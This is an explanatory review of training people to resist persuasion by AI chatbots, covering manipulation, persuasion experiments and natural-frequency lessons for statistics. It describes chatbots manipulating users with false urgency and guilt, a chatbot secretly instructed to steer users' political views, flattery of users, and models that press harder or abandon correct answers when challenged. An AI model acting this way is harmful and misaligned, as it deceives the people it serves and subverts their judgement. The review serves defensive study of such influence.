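# Training human competence as a defence against AI persuasion

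## What is a boost, and how is resistance to persuasion measured?

Chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write fluent replies, can change what people believe and choose to do. Some defences against unwanted influence change the AI system or restrict what the company that runs it can do. Others use a course, a game or a ten-minute lesson to teach people a skill to use when a chatbot tries to persuade them.

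Psychologists were teaching lessons like these before chatbots existed. They have taught people to turn percentages into counts of cases, to make decisions using a short list of yes/no questions, to check a source before trusting it, and to recognise common tricks by studying weakened examples in advance, which is called inoculation. Almost all experiments that test trained people against a persuasive AI date from 2025 and 2026, so much of the case for training still rests on inference from research that didn't involve AI.

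### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence on beliefs or actions through communication, from a doctor's explanation to a con man's sales pitch. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful form of persuasion and contrast it with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about their goals, offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if those reasons survive the listener's scrutiny. A manipulator avoids that scrutiny by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a bias. Manipulation includes deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, but excludes coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options.

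Suppose a woman's boiler breaks in January and she asks a shopping app's chatbot how she might pay for a new one. The chatbot recommends a £1,000 loan, repaid in twelve instalments of £110, for which the lender pays the app a commission. An honest chatbot could still argue for the loan while stating the £1,320 total, disclosing the commission, and pointing out the drawbacks of living in a cold house in winter. A manipulative chatbot would leave out the commission, falsely claim that the offer ends in ten minutes, and say that a good mother would not let her children freeze. False urgency and appeals to guilt are two of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues count in chatbot replies. The other six are appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, pressure to conform, making people doubt their surroundings, and making them doubt their own perception.

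A person may sign the same loan whether or not she was manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it subverts a person's own deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the result is bad for her.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. Most of the accounts collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explain it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. One influential version of the first holds that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits the concealed commission but not the guilt trip, since people being guilt-tripped usually know what the other party wants. A lesson in spotting hidden aims would therefore prepare the woman for the commission but do little for her when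 the chatbot brings up her children. A workable definition has to cover both cases, so manipulation here means influence that works by deception, hidden aims or exploited weaknesses, so that the person cannot properly judge it.

Persuasion can appeal to emotion without being manipulative. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices allow "lawful persuasion" to appeal to feelings as well as reason, as long as the system's objectives and functioning are explained.

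### One loan, four responses

The term "boost" comes from a debate about public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments "nudge" people towards better decisions by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. The standard example is automatic enrolment in a pension. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with boosts, which target competence instead of behaviour. A boost strengthens an existing skill or teaches a new one, and leaves people to decide how to use it. Because a boost needs their cooperation, its purpose must be clear to them, and they can refuse it.

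In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2025) describe boosts as interventions that improve people's competence to make informed choices that fit their own goals and preferences. They stress knowing how to do something over knowing that something is true. For example, showing someone how to find out what others say about a website is a better boost than telling her not to trust everything online, which is a weak boost at best.

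The loan can be handled in each of the available ways.

A *nudge* changes the app's screen so that it lists the cheapest loan first and preselects the shortest repayment term the customer can afford. She can override both with a tap, but the nudge can work without her noticing either.

With a *warning*, the app tells the user before the conversation starts that the assistant earns money if she borrows. Sunstein calls such notices educative nudges. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff think these largely overlap with what they call short-term boosts, which are local fixes that require a little motivation and skill. The warning gives the user a reason to be careful but no method for doing so.

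A *boost* starts earlier, perhaps weeks before the boiler fails. She learns to multiply the instalment by the number of payments, subtract the sum borrowed, and get one price from outside the conversation before agreeing to anything. If she borrows £1,000 and repays it in twelve instalments of £110, the loan costs £320. She can use the same routine when buying a car from a dealer.

A *legal rule* acts on the company. For example, a legislature might forbid chatbots to recommend credit on commission, and the woman would then need no skill to protect herself. The European Union's ban on harmful AI manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), but Akbulut and colleagues point out that it covers manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It is unclear whether an overpriced £1,000 loan would count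 as significant harm.

Supporters of nudging and supporters of boosting disagree about how well people can learn to avoid errors of judgement. Nudging grew out of the heuristics-and-biases programme, which catalogued systematic errors in human judgement. If those errors are hard to correct, and if experienced doctors and managers make them too, then teaching people looks like wasted effort and redesigning the choice looks sensible. Defenders of boosting answer that the experiments behind this view mostly gave people written puzzles, with little feedback and no chance to practise, so people who do badly on a first attempt may still be able to learn.

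Sunstein has objected that some of the best nudges already are boosts, so the new term adds little. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that the difference matters because of who controls the choice. Somebody always arranges the options, and very often it is a business with something to sell. No public authority can redesign every screen, but people can use a skill even on the screens that authorities never reach. For AI persuasion this seems the stronger argument, since the company that earns the commission also designs the conversation. It doesn't show that boosts work better, which Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff leave as an empirical question, and Herzog and Hertwig want boosts used alongside regulation.

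### The claim that boosts persist

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest a practical way to tell a nudge from a boost, which is to remove the intervention and keep everything else the same. If behaviour then reverts, the intervention was probably a nudge; if the new behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. For example, once the preselected repayment term is removed, next month's customers will choose as customers did before it was introduced. The woman who learned to multiply and subtract should keep doing so after the lesson ends.

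The "should" in this criterion rests on an explicit assumption that competences remain stable once they are in place. That is a claim about memory and habit, and a definition cannot make it true. The criterion also risks circularity. If a course teaches something real but the effect later disappears, one can always call it a short-term boost after the fact, and then no result could count against the theory. The distinction between boosts and nudges is also blurred, because a nudge that people meet every day may leave a habit that persists after the nudge is removed.

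The condition "everything else the same" is also hard to meet with AI, because the chatbot a person meets a year after training will probably be a different system that argues differently. The person could keep the skill and find that it no longer works. Evidence on whether skills last was already thin before chatbots, and Herzog and Hertwig found that very few studies had examined the long-term effectiveness of boosts.

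### Measuring resistance

The most common measure is a shift in attitude. Participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk with the AI, and rate it again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment on British political issues, compares the average opinion afterwards of people the AI tried to persuade with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The difference is the persuasive effect. The control group matters because opinions also shift a little for other reasons.

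Measuring the effect of training requires making that comparison twice, once with untrained people and once with trained people. Suppose that untrained people rate borrowing for a boiler at 62 after the chatbot's pitch and at 50 without it, while trained people rate it at 57 and 49. (These figures are invented.) The pitch moved the untrained people by 12 points and the trained people by 8, so training removed a third of the effect. A researcher who compared only 62 with 57 would credit training with 5 points of resistance, but one of those points arises because training made people slightly less favourable to loans even without the pitch.

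Some researchers sort the shifts into categories. Akbulut and colleagues record a "flip" when someone moves from the opposite side of 50 to the AI's side. A move from 48 to 52 counts as a flip, while a much larger move from 5 to 45 does not, so a flip rate and an average shift can give quite different impressions of the same conversations.

People's actions may matter more than their answers on a rating scale. The compliance rate is the share of people who take the action the persuader wanted. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial on how language models work. It counted participants as persuaded if they made a payment or, in a hotel-booking task, chose the hotel the system was promoting. Some people would have chosen that hotel anyway, and a comparison group is needed to show how many.

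Researchers often report such yes/no outcomes as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people who do it divided by the number who do not. If 50 of 100 untrained people take the loan, their odds are 50/50, or 1. If 40 of 100 trained people take it, their odds are 40/60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 1, which is 0.67. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. A ratio of 0.67 means the odds are 33 per cent lower, which sounds larger than the fall in the share of people taking the loan, from 50 to 40 per cent. The same ratio can also describe very different amounts of protection. If only 5 per cent of untrained people would take the loan, an odds ratio of 0.67 means that about 3.4 per cent of trained people would.

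The meaning of a ratio depends on the comparison group. Akbulut and colleagues compare people who talked to an AI with people who read static information cards, so a ratio above 1 means that the AI had more influence than the cards. Fan and colleagues compare trained people with untrained people, so a ratio below 1 means that the training helped.

Studies use different scales, so their results are compared using the effect size *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A 5-point difference on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points gives a *d* of 0.2. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58 per cent of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's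 average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

None of these numbers separates good judgement from plain suspicion. A person who refuses every loan, ignores every health tip and believes no headline would score as highly resistant. For news, *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends measuring discernment, which is the average rating people give to true items minus the average they give to false ones. Suppose people rate the credibility of true headlines at 70 and false ones at 40, a gap of 30. One course lowers the false headlines to 25 and leaves the true ones at 68, so the gap grows to 43. Another also lowers the false ones to 25 but lowers the true ones to 55, so the gap is still 30. A test that used only false headlines would give the two courses the same score. Since true news is far more common than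 false, the second course could easily do more harm than good.

Guay and colleagues advise researchers to look at the two averages separately as well, because the same gap can arise in several ways. They note that subtracting one average from the other treats believing a falsehood as being as bad as rejecting a truth, which is a value judgement that researchers ought to state.

Discernment can also be measured with chatbots, by comparing how people respond to honest and manipulative persuaders instead of true and false headlines. Fan and colleagues had some participants talk to an agent that sought donations for Save the Children and others to an agent that pressed for money for no cause. Fewer payments to the second agent alone would suggest discernment, while fewer payments to both would suggest general wariness. A boost in the strict sense requires more than discernment. If the woman works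 out that the loan costs £320, compares it with another offer and borrows anyway because she wants the heating on tonight, the training has succeeded, but her decision will count as a failure in the compliance rate.

### Three tests for any training

A good score straight after a lesson doesn't show whether the effect lasts. To find out, researchers have to retest both trained and untrained people weeks or months later, with no reminder in between. If the effect fades, as memories do, a repeat session may restore it, and the cost of that session should be counted as part of the cost of the training.

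A skill learned in training may not carry over to other situations. Someone who learned on examples about loans may meet a chatbot that sells vitamins, and someone who practised on written examples may face a live conversation. People may also be able to use a skill when tested but not think to use it otherwise. Herzog and Hertwig observe that medical staff who learn a simple decision tree under controlled conditions may still not use it on the job.

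A boost's effect on a population also depends on how many people it reaches. Many boosts take between a few minutes and a few hours, which is little time for one person but a lot across a country. They also require people to be able and willing to learn, and Herzog and Hertwig warn that this may exclude those with less education or fewer advantages. If a course removes a third of a chatbot's persuasive effect and one adult in ten completes it, it removes about a thirtieth of the effect across the population.

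## How does AI change people's minds?

A skill protects people from AI persuasion only if it counters whatever is changing their minds. Learning to notice flattery, for example, doesn't protect someone from a chatbot that persuades by listing facts. In the largest experiments so far, chatbots persuaded mostly with facts, or statements that sounded like facts, and produced them faster than anyone could check.

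### Speed and quantity

As late as spring 2025, it was unclear whether chatbots were more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference (*g* = 0.02, where *g* is *d* corrected for small samples). Results varied widely between studies, and several used GPT-3, which was already an old model by then.

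Newer models are much more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants exchanged text messages with a persuader about a British policy proposal for about 14 minutes, and the researchers measured the persuasive effect on the 0 to 100 scale. Nobody told participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

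The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any of the human groups. Ordinary crowd workers shifted it by 4.7 points, professional fundraisers by 6.9, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 amateurs by 7.2. The strongest human group, 56 competitive debaters, shifted it by 8.3 points. Four of them were world champions, and the debaters had picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and stood to win up to £1,000.

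Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and looked up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. These debaters were learning to persuade, so their failure to catch up doesn't show that an audience cannot learn to resist persuasion.

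The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Without these limits, it replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the quantity of information it provides. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned from it by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being understood by only 6 or 7.

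This is good evidence, though it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims. A slower AI also gives people more time to think between messages. It also seemed 7.5 points more human, which may have changed how people responded to it. Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each claim may persuade people a little more, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Only the last is an obvious error that a lesson could correct. In the other two cases people are responding to reasons, and it is harder to say what they should do differently.

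An AI that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes makes one every 23 seconds, and the reader also has to write her replies in that time. She could ask for shorter answers. If that worked as well as the slowed condition, it would remove about 4 of the AI's 14 points in that experiment and leave nearly 10. Nobody has tested whether users can do this, and the short answers would still arrive instantly.

The advantage extends to charitable donations. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7p per person over the control group. The AI, instructed to explain what each donation achieves, increased them by 21p.

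### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier study with the same lead author, first reported the link between facts and persuasion. It covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, and randomly assigned persuasion strategies to the models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's own experience) both did worse than the plain instruction to persuade, although campaigners value them.

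In these experiments, giving the model personal information, which many people fear a chatbot will use to find their weak points, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) likewise reports that customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. A lesson on keeping personal details from chatbots may be useful for other reasons, but it would do little against persuasion of this kind.

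Petrova reports that extended conversations are no more persuasive than one basic argument, whereas *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found conversations 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The choice of model may explain part of this difference. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

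Much of a model's persuasiveness is determined before the user types anything. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial learning from text. The researchers would expect a smaller gain from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. They also took a small model that can run on a laptop and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, showing the user only the chosen reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o.

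### The cost in accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* also checked 466,769 of the claims, using a model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 per cent as accurate. But accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were told to concentrate on facts. It dropped from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o and, in one of the experiments, from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5.

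The evidence suggests that lying does not make AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. False claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and they persuade about as well as true ones.

People are bad at telling true claims from false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and the answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants who received many false claims felt they had learned as much as those who received many true ones.

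Teaching people to check facts does more to make their beliefs accurate than to protect them from persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* estimates that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximise persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points while making about 22 claims, some 30 per cent of them inaccurate. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the claims cause the persuasion and their effects add up, a reader who caught and ignored every inaccurate claim would reduce the shift by about 2 points, to about 14.

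Most of the persuasion, then, comes from true statements, which a persuader can select from one side of the question. It is debatable whether people should resist such statements at all, since Hackenburg and colleagues allow that fact-heavy chatbots might leave citizens better informed. But the facts come too fast for people to examine in practice, even when the chatbot deceives nobody.

### Arguing back

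People also behave differently when they think they are talking to a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and changed their minds more.

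Tomaino's explanation is that people argue less with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and don't expect to change a machine's. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI's position was hard-coded or that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing reminds people why they hold their beliefs, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The follow-up experiments support this account. Participants argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it, and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message that they couldn't answer.

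Other research on this point is mixed. The magazine Reason describes a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards that opponent's view. But the researchers had not assigned that belief, and people who were losing may have been quicker to conclude that they faced a machine. The news site PsyPost reports that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI, and researchers writing for Tech Policy Press found little evidence that the AI's identity drove its persuasive effect. People may have less to say in defence of a conspiracy theory than of their own exercise habits. Reluctance to argue with machines can explain much of the AI's lead over the debaters only if many participants guessed they were talking to an AI.

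Still, arguing back is the most teachable defence in this research, since a one-sentence instruction was enough to make people do it more. But it strengthens whatever a person already thinks, so someone who is wrong about vaccines and argues vigorously with an accurate chatbot will stay wrong for longer.

Arguing with a chatbot is also a poor way to find out whether it is right. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its advice, it responded with more persuasion, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". Other chatbots back down when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that when UNESCO and University College London objected to correct answers about climate from 15 models, all 15 abandoned a significant share of them, mostly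 at the first objection. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which the share of replies that affirmed a repeated falsehood ranged from 0.08 to 12.3 per cent, depending on the model. Because a chatbot may defend a wrong answer or abandon a correct one, users have to check its answers elsewhere.

### Flattery

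A chatbot that gives in too easily flatters its user, and companies have a commercial reason to build one. University of Michigan researchers found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026).

It is less clear how much flattery helps a chatbot change minds. The University of British Columbia's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes the university's comparison of GPT-4 with human persuaders. GPT-4 agreed with people more often and offered more pleasantries, and people found its conversations more pleasant. But it also wrote four times as many sentences and gave practical help, such as naming vegan brands. Any of these differences could have made it more persuasive. The clearer danger is that flattery leaves a mistaken person uncorrected. Persuasion experiments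 would not detect this, because their attitude scales would show no change.

### Hidden objectives

In all the political experiments above, the researchers had people discuss the topic on which the AI was to persuade them. A company that wanted to influence its users quietly would have to wait for the topic to come up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that works.

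The researchers built their own chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had confidential instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

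Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The researchers estimate that the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points if the question had been on a ballot. The stealth effect only just reached statistical significance, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected it.

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics partway through to create more openings. Scarcity is only part of the explanation, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068. The passages naming basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open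 one, which fits the idea that quantity matters.

The tenfold gap is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the stealth mentions had happened days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the AI a chance to raise the argument within the last day, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Open persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

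A hidden objective changes views more when people are already discussing the subject. In an earlier part of the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. Views moved by 0.168 standard deviations after this one task, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is five times the stealth effect on basic income.

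Users hardly noticed the stealth campaign. Asked whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, they rated it only 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did, though they were also slightly less willing to keep using it. People in the open conversation rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who had chatted about autumn did. They could tell it was trying to persuade them, and it changed their minds anyway. Teaching people only to recognise attempts at persuasion may therefore protect them very little.

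### Where training would help

The field experiment suggests that covert political persuasion in everyday chat is a poor target for mass training. Only about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. The result might not hold for a company that pushed harder or tuned its model to persuade. But Velez and colleagues point out that such a company would also be easier to catch, because outsiders could compare the chatbot's answers over time.

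The woman with the broken boiler has none of the protections the voters had. She raised the subject of loans herself, so the app doesn't have to, and the conversation lasts as long as she is deciding. Nobody has run the eight-week experiment on shopping or credit, but training is most likely to be useful in cases like hers, when someone brings a decision to a chatbot whose operator profits from one of the answers.

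Arguing back is the only skill in the table that the experiments described here support. The case for the others is inferred from how each mechanism seems to work.

| What changes minds | Skill that might interrupt it | Where no obvious skill exists |
|---|---|---|
| Many claims, delivered fast | Ask for the single strongest reason; wait before deciding | Short, slow replies still moved opinion by almost 10 points |
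| False claims mixed with true ones | Check the few claims that the decision depends on, outside the chat | Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes |
| True claims chosen from one side | Look for the opposing case elsewhere; turn percentages into counts of cases | A newcomer to a subject cannot tell what is missing |
| Not arguing back | Write down one's own reasons first; answer the chatbot's points | Arguing defends false opinions as well as true ones |
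| Flattery and easy agreement | Ask without revealing one's own view; give no weight to praise or to a chatbot's change of mind | How much flattery persuades, and so how much a skill could save, is unknown |
| A hidden objective | Ask who profits from the advice; get one independent comparison | A single reply may contain no clue; finding the pattern takes an audit of many replies |
| Post-training that makes a model more persuasive | None | The user sees only the finished reply, so any remedy lies with the developer or a regulator |

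## Does natural-frequency training protect against misleading numbers?

Most of what persuades people in a conversation with a chatbot is true, and a true percentage can mislead anyone who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. One remedy is to turn percentages into natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from the same group of people. Psychologists have been teaching this method for more than twenty years.

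### One positive test, worked two ways

Suppose a private clinic's chatbot tells a woman that her screening mammogram was positive, that the test detects 90 per cent of breast cancers, and that the clinic can sell her a follow-up scan. She wants to know how likely it is that she has cancer.

The 90 per cent can't tell her. She needs three numbers, and Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, supply a set to work with. One per cent of the women screened have breast cancer (the prevalence, or base rate). Of the women with cancer, 90 per cent test positive (the sensitivity). Of the women without cancer, 9 per cent test positive as well (the false-positive rate). Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the three:

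P(cancer given positive) = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

= (0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

To do the same with counts, imagine 1,000 women who go for screening. Ten have cancer, and nine of those ten test positive. The other 990 don't have cancer, but about 89 of them (9 per cent) test positive.

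| | Test positive | Test negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cancer | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| All | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

So 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer, which is again about 9 per cent.

The formula is harder because its percentages describe groups of very different sizes. The 90 per cent refers to ten women and the 9 per cent to 990, so a reader has to multiply each by the size of its group before comparing them. The counts already include the group sizes, so the reader only has to do one addition and one division. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) write in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* that the representation "does part of the computation". This only works if all the counts come from one sample, because "nine out of ten" on its own is just another way of writing 90 per cent.

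Someone who starts from percentages still has to multiply to get the counts, but she does this first, one group at a time, and mostly gets whole numbers that she can picture as people.

The usual mistake is to confuse the share of ill people who test positive with the share of people who test positive who are ill. Hoffrage and colleagues describe a 1982 study in which David Eddy gave physicians a similar mammogram problem with a correct answer of 7.8 per cent. Ninety-five out of 100 answered between 70 and 80 per cent. In a later study of a bowel cancer test, researchers gave 24 physicians percentages and another 24 counts. Only 1 physician in the first group found the right answer or came close to it, while 16 in the second group found it.

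Most people do worse than those physicians. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026), a review of this research, cites a meta-analysis in which using counts instead of percentages raised the share of correct answers from about 4 per cent to 24 per cent. Adding a diagram to the counts raised it to 47 per cent, which still left about half the answers wrong.

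The clinic's chatbot can exploit the usual mistake without saying anything false. "This test detects 90 per cent of cancers, and yours was positive" is true, and it will frighten many women into buying the scan. If an insurer wants to avoid paying for the scan, its chatbot could say, also truthfully, that nine in ten women with a positive result don't have cancer. It is also true that a woman who tests positive is about nine times as likely to have cancer as she was before the test. The counts show that all three statements describe the same 98 women. She can't decide whether to have the scan from the counts alone, and a 9 per cent chance of cancer may be a very good reason to have one.

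### Half of what?

Relative risk produces the same confusion with simpler arithmetic. Suppose 2 in 10,000 people have a stroke in a given year, and a drug lowers this to 1 in 10,000. The relative risk reduction is the fall divided by the original risk, (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 50 per cent. The absolute risk reduction is the fall itself, 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. "Halves your risk" and "prevents one stroke for every 10,000 people who take it" both accurately describe this drug.

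"Halves your risk" is equally accurate for a drug that lowers the risk of a stroke from 2 in 10,000 to 1 and for one that lowers it from 2,000 in 10,000 to 1,000, but the second drug prevents a thousand times as many strokes. Lee et al. (2025) give the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 60 per cent compared with a placebo. A patient who hears only that can't tell how likely a heart attack was to begin with.

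A chatbot selling the first drug can also switch between the two framings. If the drug raises the risk of a dangerous blood clot from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the chatbot can say that the drug halves the risk of stroke and causes only one extra clot per 10,000 people. In counts, the drug prevents one stroke and causes one extra clot for every 10,000 people who take it. A chatbot designed to put people off the drug would say that it doubles the risk of clots and prevents only one stroke per 10,000 people.

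A person trained in natural frequencies who hears "halves your risk" can't convert it into counts, because the base rate is missing. She can only notice the gap and ask "half of what?" Standard training exercises give her little practice at this, because they supply the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate for her to combine, whereas someone trying to persuade her can leave one out.

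The closest test of this kind of reframing measured decisions instead of calculations. In *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues taught effect size, probability and sampling to medical students and residents in Argentina. The framing effect, a change in people's decisions when the same facts are worded differently, shrank after the course but did not disappear. The researchers compared the same people before and after the course, so some of the change may have come from seeing the questions twice.

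### What people remember

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer (2001) compared two ways of teaching people to solve problems like the mammogram one. Rule training taught participants to put the percentages into Bayes' formula, and frequency training taught them to turn the percentages into a grid or tree of counts. According to Fenwick and colleagues' summary, hardly anyone could solve the problems before training. Straight afterwards, accuracy was about 60 per cent with the rule and 75 to 90 per cent with frequencies, and both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems. Five weeks later, the rule group had fallen to around 20 per cent, while the frequency group had largely kept its accuracy.

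In another condition, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered rule-trained participants a reward for doing well, and their accuracy stayed at about 70 per cent. Interviews suggested that some had studied to earn the bonus. So people can retain the formula if they have a reason to practise it. This does little for a defence against persuasion, because people are not paid to study for a conversation with a chatbot and don't know when one will happen.

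Two other studies found the same difference between the methods. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, whose study Fenwick and colleagues also summarise, gave medical students a one-hour tutorial. Two months later, 47 per cent of the frequency group solved the problem, compared with 16 per cent of the rule group. For *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students either the formula or one of three layouts for counts. The groups did equally well at first, but after four weeks the formula group solved fewer problems than any other group.

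Natural frequencies are easier to remember than a formula, but people can still forget how to use them. Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues (2004), in *Explaining computation of predictive values*, compared frequency trees with two-by-two tables like the one above. At the end of the training, 59 per cent of the tree group solved at least four of five problems. At the follow-up, without the instructions, only 26 per cent did, and 72 per cent solved one or none. The table group did about the same.

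The most informative study, *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* by Steib, Büchter and colleagues, randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses, each lasting about half an hour, or to no course. All the students were tested before the courses, straight after them and eight weeks later. The course that taught only natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by 41 percentage points straight after training, and the share was still 19 points above its starting level eight weeks later. Untrained students also improved by about 10 points over the eight weeks, presumably because they had seen such problems before, so only about 9 points of the lasting gain came from the course.

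A course that combined frequencies with a drawing called a double tree did much better. A double tree splits the 1,000 women into those with and without cancer, splits each group by test result, and then rejoins the branches to bring all the positive tests together, so the reader can see both the 9 and the 98. The course raised accuracy by 57 points at first and by 42 after eight weeks, which was about 32 points more than no training. At eight weeks, half of the students still drew the tree with counts.

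Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, found no lasting benefit overall. They randomly assigned 232 South Korean medical students to watch a 15-minute video on either frequency trees or the conditional probability formula. Both groups improved, but a month later both were close to where they had started. Any difference between the methods would have been hard to detect, because the students answered 69 per cent of the questions correctly before the video and the formula video also used a table of counts to explain the formula.

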